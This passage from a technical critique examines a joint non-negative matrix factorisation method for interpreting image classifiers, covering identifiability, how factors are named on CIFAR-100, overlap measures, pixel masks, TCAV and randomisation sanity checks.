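For cases where nothing is known about groups, the 2022 paper combines total variation with soft orthogonality:

$$
\lambda_{F1}\|F\|_{TV}+\lambda_{F2}\operatorname{tr}(F^\top SF),\qquad
\operatorname{tr}(F^\top SF)=\sum_k\sum_{r\ne s}F_{rk}F_{sk}
$$

Here S is the d × d matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere (the paper prints its size as N × N, which doesn't fit the formula). The orthogonality term multiplies the weights of different factors in the same image. An image with weights (1, 0) incurs no penalty, while one with (0.5, 0.5) incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the term favours assigning each image to a single factor. It is "soft" because it penalises overlap but still allows it.

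Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring entries and so favours long stretches of equal values. This makes sense for a photograph, where neighbouring entries are adjacent pixels. In a row of F, neighbouring entries correspond to images that happen to be adjacent in the probe set. Shuffling the images would change this penalty but leave J unchanged. If the images were sorted by class, the penalty would pull images of the same class towards the same weights, and the labels would influence the factors unnoticed. The printed update for F also has a term in the numerator that is negative wherever a weight is larger than its neighbours, so a large λ_F1 could produce negative weights.

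### Layers with negative activations

For these layers Saini and Papalexakis point to semi-NMF, a method of Ding, Li and Jordan, but give no formula for the joint model. For one layer it solves

$$
\min_{O_j,\;F\ge 0}\|A_j-O_jF\|_F^2
$$

where only F has to be non-negative. With F fixed, the best O_j is an ordinary least-squares solution, A_jFᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹, provided that the inverse exists. The update for F needs a different multiplier, because O_jᵀA_j and O_jᵀO_j can now contain negative numbers.

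### Running cost

The 2022 paper reports that analysing three layers of a trained network over 3,000 images took less than 15 minutes. It does not specify the hardware or the number of rounds.

Nearly all the computation is multiplying the data by the factors. If the three layers were the first three stages of ResNet-18, the stacked matrix would have 117,760 rows. With 20 factors, computing WᵀX would take about 7 billion multiplications, and the corresponding product for the patterns would take as many. The remaining products take little computation if the program computes the small d × d matrices WᵀW and FFᵀ first. Computing D_iFᵀ alone requires one multiplication for each combination of pixel, image and factor, so the work of updating P_i grows with the number of images, although the complexity Saini and Papalexakis list for this update does not.

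This takes a modest amount of computing, and memory is likely to become a limit before computing time does. The data in this example fill about 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Faster algorithms exist, such as the one Cohen and Leplat point to for squared error, which updates one factor at a time by least squares.

### Different factors from the same data

The order of the factors is arbitrary, since swapping two columns in every P_i and O_j and the same two rows of F leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The overall size of a row of F is also arbitrary unless a rule fixes the scale, so a weight of 5 on one factor and 2 on another does not show that the first matters more to the image. Comparing the sizes of a factor's patterns across blocks is more meaningful, because any rescaling multiplies them by the same number in every block.

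Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, therefore call an exact factorisation unique if all others with the same number of factors differ from it only in order and scale. Many factorisations fail even this test. Take three images with

$$
D=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad
A=\begin{pmatrix}6&4&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

One exact solution is

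$$
P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
O=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
F=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

and another is

$$
P'=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad
O'=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad
F'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Both solutions reproduce every number. In the first, each factor has one pixel and one neuron, and all three images contain both factors. In the second, each factor involves every pixel and neuron, image 1 contains only one factor, image 3 contains only the other, and image 2 is halfway between them. An analyst would describe the network differently depending on which solution the program returned, and the error can't be used to choose between the two.

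The first solution leaves room for another because F has no zeros. Gillis and Rajkó prove that in a unique factorisation no factor may be active everywhere that another one is. This holds for the images in F and for the rows of W. Suppose every row in factor 2's pattern also appears in factor 1's. Then a small amount ε of pattern 2 can be taken out of pattern 1 without creating negative numbers, and larger weights on factor 2 can make up the difference:

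$$
w_1f_1+w_2f_2=(w_1-\varepsilon w_2)f_1+w_2(f_2+\varepsilon f_1)
$$

Here w_1 and w_2 are columns of W, and f_1 and f_2 are rows of F. For two factors the condition is also sufficient, so the exact solution of the worked example is unique.

With more factors, uniqueness needs stronger conditions. One is that both matrices are separable, meaning that every factor has at least one image that contains no other factor and at least one pixel or neuron that belongs to no other factor. The idea comes from the analysis of multi-band images of materials. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) explains that it is known there as the pure-pixel assumption, which means that each material has at least one pixel containing only that material. Gillis and Rajkó note that in most data sets, the two matrices are not both separable.

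The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker than separability. With three factors, an image's weights, scaled to sum to 1, are a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure images. Separability requires an image at every corner. The sufficiently scattered condition requires the region spanned by the images to contain the circle that touches all three sides of the triangle, plus a mild technical requirement. Every side must still have images on it, as *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) also points out for the general case, so every factor must be absent from some images. If both F and W meet the condition and d equals the rank of the data, the exact factorisation is unique, according to a theorem restated in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024). Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, meaning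 that no efficient method is known for all cases.

*Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that a factor matrix with more rows is more likely to meet these conditions. Joint factorisation helps because each added layer gives W more rows and can supply a neuron that belongs to only one factor. More varied images help F in the same way. In the example above, adding one image that contains only the first pixel and neuron, and another that contains only the second pair, would rule out every solution except the first.

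When semi-NMF is applied to activations alone with two or more factors, the solution is never unique, because an analyst can replace F by QF and O_j by O_jQ⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q without negative entries. When the inputs are factorised too, their pixel patterns must stay non-negative, which restricts the choice of Q. Some tensor models, by contrast, have unique solutions under mild conditions.

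All these theorems assume an exact fit, which none of the published experiments achieves, so they can't prove that the published factors are uniquely determined. But Gillis and Rajkó show that individual factors can be determined even when others are not, which suggests that an analyst can repeat the factorisation and trust the factors that appear in every run.

Repetition is also necessary because J has a single valley in F when the patterns are fixed, and in the patterns when F is fixed, but not in both together. For example, if the product pf is meant to approximate 1, then (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give exactly 1, but the point midway between them, (1.25, 1.25), gives 1.56. In larger problems the valleys can have different depths, and the random start influences where the updates end up. Yang notes that finding the deepest valley is NP-hard. The usual remedy is to run the program from many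 starting points and keep the result with the lowest error. Saini and Papalexakis don't mention repeated runs in either the 2018 or the 2022 paper.

### The number of factors

The error can't determine d either. Adding a factor never raises the lowest possible error, because the new factor can have zero weights. A small d forces unrelated images to share factors, while a large d can split one pattern across several factors or give a single block its own factors. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, the factors for d = 20 need not include those for d = 10, so changing d can change every factor and its interpretation.

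The norm penalties in effect penalise each factor's total strength, so a large enough penalty can in principle remove weak factors altogether. Cohen and Leplat describe this as semi-automatic selection of the number of factors, although they have no guarantee that it always works. The main experiment used an effective penalty of 0.01, which could remove only factors that contribute almost nothing.

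For the digit network, Saini and Papalexakis tried 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 factors. In the later experiments on photographs, they used 20 factors for CIFAR-100 and 10 for a network trained and probed on CIFAR-10, without explaining why. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses, and CIFAR-10 has 10 classes. If these counts guided the choice, the factorisation used some information from the labels, and this could account for part of the match between factors and superclasses. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of factors, such as 15 and 30, would show how much the match depends on that choice.

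## What each factor matrix is taken to mean

After the fit, the analyst must work out what each factor represents. Row r of F holds the images' weights on factor r, column r of each O_j holds the neurons' weights, and column r of each P_i holds the pixels' weights. Saini and Papalexakis's main experiment uses 20 factors and three layers of a ResNet-18 that classifies about 74% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. In this experiment, they first use F to name the factors, then apply the same names to the neurons and pixels.

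### Naming factors by their images

For each factor, Saini and Papalexakis sort the images by weight and look at the top 20. They also add up the weights of all images in each class c:

$$
s_r(c)=\sum_{k\in c}F_{rk}
$$

The classes with the largest totals, usually three or four, describe the factor, and its name comes from the leading superclass. Krizhevsky lists five classes for each CIFAR-100 superclass. The trees superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

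The class labels are used only to name the factors, so someone with unlabelled photographs could name the same factors by looking at the top images. Text analysts already name factors in a similar way. *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* gives the example of a factor in a collection of medical abstracts that a user might label "heart" because of its highest-weighted terms.

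Saini and Papalexakis (2020) list all 20 factors. The last column below shows how many of the leading classes belong to the superclass in the factor's name, according to Krizhevsky's list.

| Factor | Leading classes | Name | Matching classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bed, television, wardrobe | household furniture | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | kangaroo, beaver, bear | large omnivores and herbivores | 1 of 3 |
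| 2 | mountain, castle, bridge | large man-made outdoor things | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | willow, maple, pine, oak | trees | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | shark, dolphin, whale | fish and aquatic mammals | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | bee, beetle, spider | insects | 2 of 3 |
| 6 | tulip, rose, poppy | flowers | 3 of 3 |
| 7 | oak, willow, maple, pine | trees | 4 of 4 |
| 8 | telephone, cockroach, cup | household electrical devices | 1 of 3 |
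| 9 | hamster, cockroach, mouse | small mammals | 2 of 3 |
| 10 | boy, woman, girl, baby | people | 4 of 4 |
| 11 | aquarium fish, trout | fish | 2 of 2 |
| 12 | lawn mower, camel | large omnivores and herbivores | 1 of 2 |
| 13 | motorcycle, bicycle, tiger | vehicles 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 14 | sea, plain, cloud, mountain | large natural outdoor scenes | 4 of 4 |
| 15 | caterpillar, skunk, worm | reptiles | 0 of 3 |
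| 16 | apple, orange, pear | fruit and vegetables | 3 of 3 |
| 17 | hamster, raccoon, wolf | medium-sized mammals | 1 of 3 |
| 18 | castle, house, wardrobe | large man-made outdoor things | 2 of 3 |
| 19 | plate, cup, bowl | food containers | 3 of 3 |

In nine factors, every leading class fits the factor's name. Factor 4 has a double name because Krizhevsky puts sharks with the fish, and dolphins and whales with the aquatic mammals. Three random classes would all come from one superclass only about once in 800 draws, so nine such factors are not a coincidence. The groupings could still reflect how alike the photographs look rather than anything the network has learned.

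Other factors are mixed. Factor 8 combines telephones, cockroaches and cups, and only the telephones are household electrical devices. Photographs of all three often show a single object against a plain background, so the factor may represent that layout. Factor 12 is named after camels, although they rank second to lawn mowers.

Factor 15 is named "reptiles", although its top three classes, caterpillar, skunk and worm, are not reptiles. This can happen if a factor is named after the superclass with the largest total, summed over its five classes. For example, if caterpillar, skunk and worm have totals of 9, 8 and 8, and each reptile class has 6, no reptile class reaches the top three. But the reptiles together have 30, which may be more than any other superclass. Readers could then infer little from the name about the images at the top of the ranking.

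A factor can be coherent even if it matches the superclasses poorly, because Krizhevsky's groups follow meaning more than appearance. Mountains, castles and bridges are all large and often photographed against the sky, and a spider looks much like an insect at 32 × 32 pixels. The groups don't always follow meaning strictly either. Krizhevsky concedes, for example, that bears aren't really carnivores.

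The 20 factors also don't reproduce the list of 20 superclasses. Factors 3 and 7 both correspond to trees, with the same four leading classes in a different order. Two factors are named after large man-made outdoor things, and two after large omnivores and herbivores. No factor is named after the large carnivores, the non-insect invertebrates or the second group of vehicles.

In the 2022 version of the table, Saini and Papalexakis print ten of the twenty rows and omit the rest for brevity. All the leading classes match in seven of the printed rows but in only two of the omitted ones, so the shorter table makes the match look closer than the full table does. The omitted rows include factors 8, 12 and 15.

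Even a clean row of the table shows only the top-ranked images and classes. Twenty images are less than 1% of a probe set of 3,000, and a list of leading classes doesn't show how much more weight they have than the others. The table would look the same whether the tree classes held 80% of the total weight in row 3 of F or only 15%, with the rest scattered over all the other classes. An even spread over the superclasses would give the trees about 5%. Printing the actual share next to each name would show how much of the factor the name covers.

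### How much the factors overlap in each layer

A column of O_j can have tens of thousands of entries, too many to inspect one by one. Saini and Papalexakis instead compare the columns in pairs, using their cosine similarity. For the columns o_r and o_s of factors r and s, it is

$$
c_{rs}=\frac{o_r^\top o_s}{\|o_r\|\,\|o_s\|}
$$

Since the columns have no negative entries, this number lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the two factors have no neuron in common, and 1 when one column is a multiple of the other. With 20 factors, each layer gives a symmetric 20 × 20 matrix that has ones on its diagonal and covers 190 pairs.

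In the ResNet-18, the off-diagonal values fall from the shallowest of the three layers to the deepest. Saini and Papalexakis conclude that the concepts become more separate with depth, and compare this with an earlier finding by Raghu and colleagues. Their conclusion is plausible because filters near the input respond to edges and colours, which appear in pictures of both trees and people, while later filters can respond to things found in only one of the two.

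But cosine similarity depends mostly on the neurons with the largest weights, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean, as they take it to, that many of the same neurons fire for both factors. The columns (10, 1) and (1, 10) use the same two neurons, but their similarity is only 0.2. The columns (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) share just one neuron of three, and their similarity is 0.99.

The similarity also falls if the factors use fewer neurons. Suppose each factor uses a random fraction p of a layer's neurons, all with equal weight. Two factors then share a fraction p² of the layer, and their cosine similarity is about p²/p = p. If p drops from 0.6 in one layer to 0.2 in another, so does the similarity, although each factor's neurons are random in both layers. To separate the two effects, an analyst would need to report how many neurons each factor uses.

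The same filter at two positions counts as two neurons, so two factors that rely on the same filters can also look unrelated if one has its objects on the left and the other on the right. Summing each column over the positions within each channel before comparing would show whether the factors use different filters.

Saini and Papalexakis summarise each matrix by its eigenvalues to follow the trend across layers. For a symmetric matrix like this one, the eigenvalues measure how much of the total lies along each of 20 perpendicular directions. If the factors overlap heavily, most of the total lies along one direction. The eigenvalues always add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which here is 20, so their average is exactly 1 in every layer, however much the factors overlap. In the caption of their plot, they claim that the average eigenvalue gets closer to 1 as the matrix gets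 closer to the identity matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. That can't be right if the average is taken over all the eigenvalues.

In the main text, Saini and Papalexakis refer to the mean of the first K eigenvalues, and this does carry information as long as K is below 20. If every pair of factors has the same similarity c, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 19c and the other 19 are 1 − c:

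| Similarity c of every pair | Largest eigenvalue | Each of the other 19 | Mean of all 20 | Mean of the largest 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean of the largest few is never below 1, and it equals 1 only for the identity matrix. Saini and Papalexakis report that separation increases with depth in both the ResNet-18 and VGG-11, an older convolutional network with 11 layers. They restrict the claim to the layers before the classification output. A single average can't show which factors still overlap, though. The two tree factors could remain nearly identical in the deepest layer while the mean falls.

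### What a factor's picture contains

The numbers in column r of P₀, P₁ and P₂, arranged in a 32 × 32 grid, form a small colour picture. Saini and Papalexakis read this picture both as the average pixel pattern of the images that belong to the factor and as a mask that marks the important pixels. The mathematics supports only the first reading.

Once F is known, the best P_i depends only on F and the original pixels. Ignoring the weak penalty on P_i, it solves

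$$
\min_{P_i\ge 0}\|D_i-P_iF\|_F^2
$$

This is a non-negative least-squares problem, and it splits into a separate small problem for each row, as Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, points out. For each pixel, the fit looks for 20 non-negative numbers that best predict the pixel's brightness in all the images from their weights in F. Setting the derivative to zero gives the entry for pixel x and factor r:

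$$
P_{xr}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\sum_k F_{rk}\Bigl(D_{xk}-\sum_{s\ne r}P_{xs}F_{sk}\Bigr)}{\sum_k F_{rk}^2}\right)
$$

The inner bracket is the part of the pixel's brightness in image k that the other factors don't account for. If no image has weight on more than one factor, nothing is subtracted for the images with weight on this factor, and the formula becomes a weighted average multiplied by a constant. Suppose three images have weights 2, 1 and 0 on a factor, and a pixel has brightness 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in them. The weighted average is (1.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.7, and the formula gives 2.1/5 = 0.42. The formula gives 3/5 of the weighted average at every pixel, so the factor's picture is a dimmer version of the average picture.

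In k-means, a standard clustering method, each image has weight 1 on one factor and 0 on all others, so the columns of F are exactly the cluster averages (Gillis, 2017, *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*). In practice, the columns of F are not such simple averages. When two factors are active in the same images, the picture of each shows what the other does not account for. This may be why the picture for factor 3 is brightest in its right half, since factor 7 has the same four tree classes and could account for much of the left half.

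The activations do not appear in the formula, so they affect the picture only through F, by helping to determine which images have high weights on the factor. A bright area in the picture is one where those images tend to be bright, whether or not the network used it. Schwalbe writes that including pixels and single neurons takes much more memory than factorising channels alone, but links concepts a little more directly to parts of the input, though here only by co-occurrence.

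### Masks for a mountain, a willow and a tulip

Saini and Papalexakis turn a factor's picture into a mask by keeping the pixels above the picture's median value and blacking out the rest. They then lay the mask over the factor's top-ranked image.

The mask keeps the values above the median, which is about 512 of the 1,024 in one colour channel, whether the picture shows a sharp object in one corner or an almost uniform grey. These are the brighter values, so a dark object on a light background would tend to disappear. The factor has only one mask for all its images, so the mask keeps the same pixels whether a flower is at the edge of the photograph or in the middle. Methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM, by contrast, compute a new explanation for each image.

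Saini and Papalexakis discuss three examples. The top image for factor 2 shows a mountain, even though the factor's name refers to man-made things. The factor's picture has bands of blue, green and red that fit many outdoor photographs, and it contains no outline of a mountain or a castle.

The top image for factor 6 is a tulip, and the mask keeps the pixels around its petals. Saini and Papalexakis consider this appropriate for a factor about flowers. An average of flower photographs would produce the same result, since people usually put the flower in the middle and petals are often brighter than leaves.

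The willow, the top image for factor 3, appears only in the 2020 paper. The factor has high values on the right, especially in green and red, so the mask should favour that half. But Saini and Papalexakis call the right half of the willow image redundant and say the left half contains the basic contours, shapes and colours. For the tulip, they had treated the strongly weighted pixels as the important ones. If high values can mean either that an area matters or that it is redundant, any mask would fit the interpretation.

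### Nearest neighbours

Column k of F describes image k by 20 weights, so an analyst can look for the images with the most similar columns. Saini and Papalexakis take about 30 such neighbours for an image and count how often each factor is the strongest. They see this as a way to interpret single images, although in a comparison table in their 2020 paper they rate the method's analysis of individual inputs as only "partial".

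*A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (Türkmen, 2015) distinguishes soft clustering, where an item can belong to several clusters to different degrees, from hard clustering, where it belongs to exactly one. Counting only the strongest factor turns a soft clustering into a hard one, so an image with weights of 0.51 on trees and 0.49 on outdoor scenes counts only as a tree.

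The mountain's neighbours include images from the tree factors 3 and 7. The tulip's neighbours include images from factor 16 (fruit and vegetables), a grouping Saini and Papalexakis find semantically plausible. Tulips, apples and oranges are also all rounded and brightly coloured, so colour alone might bring them together. Some mixing would also be unavoidable if the 3,000 images were spread evenly over the classes, because there would be only 29 other tulips to fill 30 places.

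The choice of neighbours also depends on the scale of the rows of F, because a row with larger numbers has more influence on most distances. In the main experiment, the penalties set this scale. At their balance point, the length of a row is proportional to the square root of the factor's total strength, so a factor that contributes four times as much to the approximation has a row twice as long. Factors that account for more brightness or activity therefore have more influence on which images are judged similar.

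Saini and Papalexakis tested whether the relationships between images stay the same when the penalty changes. They fitted F with λ_F set to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and for each setting computed the matrix FᵀF, which contains the dot product of every pair of image columns. They then compared these matrices using centred kernel alignment, a kind of correlation that equals 1 when two matrices agree up to scale after centring. Every pair of different settings scored 0.95 or 0.96.

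These scores suggest that similar images stay similar, which supports the use of neighbours, but they don't show that the same factors recur. If Q is a rotation, replacing F by QF leaves FᵀF unchanged because QᵀQ is the identity. Yet each row of the new F may mix several of the old rows. Non-negativity rules out many such rotations but not all. To check the names in the factor table, an analyst would have to match the rows of one F with those of another and see whether matched rows have the same leading classes.

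### Digits in a badly trained network

The factors' pictures are easier to recognise in the smaller 2018 experiments on handwritten digits. In one experiment, Saini and Papalexakis trained the two-layer digit network on one class at a time, starting with all the images of 9. After a single pass through the data, the network recognised most of the 9s but few other digits, and classified 9% of the test images correctly overall.

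Saini and Papalexakis then matched the factors' pictures to digits and compared the neurons of the second convolutional layer. Neurons that were active for 9 were also active for 1 and 6, which they attribute to a common structure in these digits. Neurons for 1 were also active for 7 and 9, and the neurons for 7 and 2 overlapped similarly. The neurons for 0 differed from those for 3 and 8.

Shape explains some of these groups well. For example, the digits 1, 7 and 9 all have a long downward stroke. It is less obvious why 0 and 8 have separate neurons, since both consist of closed curves. Saini and Papalexakis had hoped to find a round stroke shared by 0, 6 and 9, but they report only the link between 6 and 9.

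Saini and Papalexakis also plot the weight of every neuron on each of 10 factors. Most of the network shows little activity, and they conclude that training left the network badly underused. But a low weight doesn't prove that a neuron is useless. The fit minimises squared error, so a neuron with small outputs gets small weights even if those outputs reliably differ between digits. Dividing each neuron's weights by its largest activation would make such neurons visible.

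The two papers from 2018 also describe the training differently. In the second, Saini and Papalexakis show the factors and neurons from a network trained only on the digit 9, and observe that the network responds mostly to shapes resembling a 9 or parts of one. They may have trained two networks, or described one network in two ways. An accuracy of 9% would be expected from a network that answers "9" every time, and the network they trained only on 0s also scored 9%. Training on one class after another, however, usually leaves a network best at the last class, not the first. If this network was trained only on 9s, its filters were never trained to tell digits apart, and the overlaps between 1 and 7 or between 7 and 2 must come from those filters and the shapes of the digits.

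## Whether the factors describe the network or only the images

Many photographs of trees are green and finely textured, with sky at the top. Because the objective includes the pixels, the factorisation could group these photographs without any help from the activations. Leaving the pixels out wouldn't show that a factor describes the network, because similar photographs tend to produce similar activations even when the filters are random. A factor that groups photographs of trees might therefore reflect the photographs, the general effect of convolutions on similar photographs, or something the network learned. A network can also separate trees from other things in one of its layers without using that separation in its final answer.

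### TCAV and a network probed with unfamiliar classes

Saini and Papalexakis tested whether a network would group unfamiliar photographs sensibly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has four vehicle classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse). They then probed it with photographs from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, and extracted 20 factors.

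To assess the groups they used TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method by Been Kim and colleagues. An analyst collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with some other images, and records one layer's activations for both sets. A linear classifier learns to separate the sets, and the concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the examples of the concept. TCAV then tests whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class c. Schwalbe describes this sensitivity as a partial derivative along the vector:

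$$
S_c(x)=\nabla h_c(a(x))^\top v,\qquad
\mathrm{TCAV}_c=\text{share of images } x \text{ in class } c \text{ with } S_c(x)>0
$$

Here a(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and h_c is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for class c. If moving the activations a step towards stripes raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Saini and Papalexakis used the images of each factor as the examples of a concept, and computed a score for every CIFAR-10 class. They ran the test on both of the models that push different images towards different factors. These are the main results they discuss:

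| Model | Leading CIFAR-100 classes of the factor | CIFAR-10 classes with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group-sparse | dolphin, whale, plain | ship, airplane, bird |
| Group-sparse | pickup truck, lawn mower, telephone | automobile, truck |
| Total variation | train, bridge, castle | truck, airplane, ship |
| Total variation | cattle, elephant, camel | cat, deer, horse |

The pairings look sensible, but some could easily arise by chance. If the ten classes were in random order, the top three would all be animals one time in six. Automobile and truck would take the top two places only about one time in 45, so that result is more impressive. Saini and Papalexakis don't mention the telephones in the same factor.

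They explain the first result by the blue backdrop that ships, airplanes and birds share with dolphins, whales and open plains. If they are right, TCAV has shown that moving the network's activations towards those of blue photographs raises its score for ships. But this doesn't confirm that the factor describes the neurons, because TCAV computes v from the images and never uses the factor's neuron pattern in O_j. Someone who picked out blue photographs by hand, or by factorising the pixels alone, could get much the same scores. A more direct test would replace v with the factor's own column of O_j, scaled to length 1.

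Saini and Papalexakis also plot scores for all 40 factors in the two models but discuss only a few. Besides the mixture of lions, plates and hamsters mentioned earlier, the group-sparse model has a factor for dolphin, cockroach and otter, and the total-variation model has one for cockroach, chair and plain. Saini and Papalexakis don't discuss these. One of the ten classes always scores highest, even for a meaningless collection of images, so Kim and colleagues compared their scores with those from random collections. Saini and Papalexakis don't mention doing this.

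The paper's factor tables contain better evidence that the network affects the factors. In the main experiment, where the network was trained on CIFAR-100, eight of the 20 factors had all their leading classes in one superclass. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, this was true of three factors in the group-sparse model (natural scenes, flowers and small mammals) and one in the total-variation model (large herbivores). All these runs used CIFAR-100 photographs, so if the factors depended only on the images, changing the network should have made no difference. But the penalties changed too, and they may explain some of the difference. The main experiment may also have included the network's class scores, which nearly reveal the labels.

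### Comparisons with LIME and Grad-CAM

Saini and Papalexakis also set their pixel masks beside explanations from other methods. LIME divides an image into patches of similar colour, hides random selections of them, and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the class score. It highlights the patches that raise the score most. Grad-CAM uses the channels of the last convolutional layer instead. With A^k as the grid of activations in channel k and Z as the number of positions, it computes

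$$
\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,w}\frac{\partial h_c}{\partial A^k_{uw}},\qquad
M=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Bigr)
$$

The weight α_k is large if stronger activity in channel k would raise the score for class c. The map M is bright where such channels are active. The extension Grad-CAM++ weights the channels differently.

LIME did not work on 32 × 32 images, so Saini and Papalexakis trained another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 images of 128 × 128 pixels and showed LIME's explanations for the top images of six factors. For Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, they used a network trained and probed on CIFAR-10, with one top image for each of its ten factors. They report that their own masks mostly cover the object, as with an airplane and a frog, but tend to mark the background for a cat and a truck.

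They made all these comparisons by eye. As with the tulip, almost any mask that favours the middle of the frame will fit a centred subject. A simple test would be to swap the masks between factors. If the frog's mask covered the airplane just as well, its agreement with Grad-CAM would be little evidence that the mask is specific to frogs.

A more general reason to distrust such comparisons is that a picture can look like a good explanation of a network and contain no information about it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network or training data, produces pictures very similar to some methods' explanations.

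The labels of the ten top images are a little more informative. Horse appears twice, bird never, and each of the other eight classes once. Ten images drawn at random from ten equally common classes would include at least nine of the classes less than 2% of the time. The factors therefore seem to correspond to the classes to some extent. However, different factors tend to have different top images anyway, and classes such as ships and frogs also differ in colour and background.

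### Robustness to the penalty

Saini and Papalexakis's check on the penalty λ_F, described earlier, used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the similarities between images. For two versions of F, the CKA is

$$
\mathrm{CKA}(F_1,F_2)=\frac{\langle K_1,K_2\rangle}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F},\qquad
K_m=\bar F_m^\top\bar F_m
$$

where F̄_m is F_m after subtracting each row's average. K_m contains the similarity of every pair of images, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

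Even a perfect score would not show that the factors had stayed the same. An earlier example had two exact solutions for the same data:

$$
F=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad
F'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

After centring, both give a multiple of the same similarity matrix,

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

so their CKA is exactly 1.

The distance between settings of λ_F had little effect on the score. Settings that differed by a factor of 10 scored 0.96, and those that differed by a factor of 1,000 scored 0.95, as one would expect if the penalty was too weak to matter in any of the runs. The remaining difference from 1 may come from the random starting values. If each run started from different values, the table is also a small test of restarts, but Saini and Papalexakis don't say whether it did. They report no comparison for other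 values of d.

Stability also doesn't show where the similarities come from. If F reflected only which photographs look alike, it would still be stable across settings. Computing the CKA between F and the raw pixels would help. A value near 0.95 would suggest that the factorisation had added little to what the photographs already contained.

### Tests with randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more direct way to check whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. Their first test replaces the trained weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. They applied it to several networks, including Inception v3, a large image classifier. They randomised its weights step by step, from the output layer down to the input. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method for highlighting pixels, produced almost the same pictures throughout. The pictures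 from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so those two methods passed the test.

The second test compared explanations from a network trained on the correct labels with those from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Even with the shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

The tests also showed that judging explanations by eye is unreliable. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several parts of the network had random weights. But the correlation with the original explanation, taking into account whether values were positive or negative, fell to about zero almost immediately.

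Saini and Papalexakis cite this work in 2020 and 2022 but report no such test. For joint factorisation, the test would involve passing the same photographs through an untrained ResNet-18 and factorising the results with the same d. Some of the factors could well reappear, since Adebayo and colleagues point to earlier findings that untrained convolutional networks already produce useful representations of images.

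Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise does very well on tests that reward an explanation for changing when the network's weights are randomised, because two noisy pictures have little in common. Joint factorisation has a similar problem, since its factors may vary with the random start. So if the factors describe the network, those from a trained and an untrained network should differ by more than those from two runs on the same trained network.

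Binder and colleagues also found that randomising from the top leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. When they randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. Randomising from the top would be even less suitable for joint factorisation, because an early layer's activations can't change until the randomisation reaches that layer. The test should use a fully untrained network. The analyst should also divide each block by its Frobenius norm in both runs, since untrained layers may produce much larger or smaller activations, which would change the balance between pixels and activations.

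To reduce the reward for noise, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much more complex an explanation becomes after full randomisation. They used the entropy of its values, which is higher when the values are more evenly spread. A similar measure could be computed here from s_r(c), the total weight of class c in factor r:

$$
n_r=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_c p_r(c)\ln p_r(c)\Bigr),\qquad
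p_r(c)=\frac{s_r(c)}{\sum_{b}s_r(b)}
$$

This is the effective number of classes in a factor. It equals 5 if the weight is spread evenly over five classes, and 100 if over all of CIFAR-100. If the trained network's factors had values around 10 and the untrained network's around 60, training would have made the factors more class-specific.

Randomisation tests are now in regular use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, includes one for the explanations of its own image classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating randomisation tests as formal statistical tests. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper lists AI equivalents from several families of methods, in which an analysis finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights.

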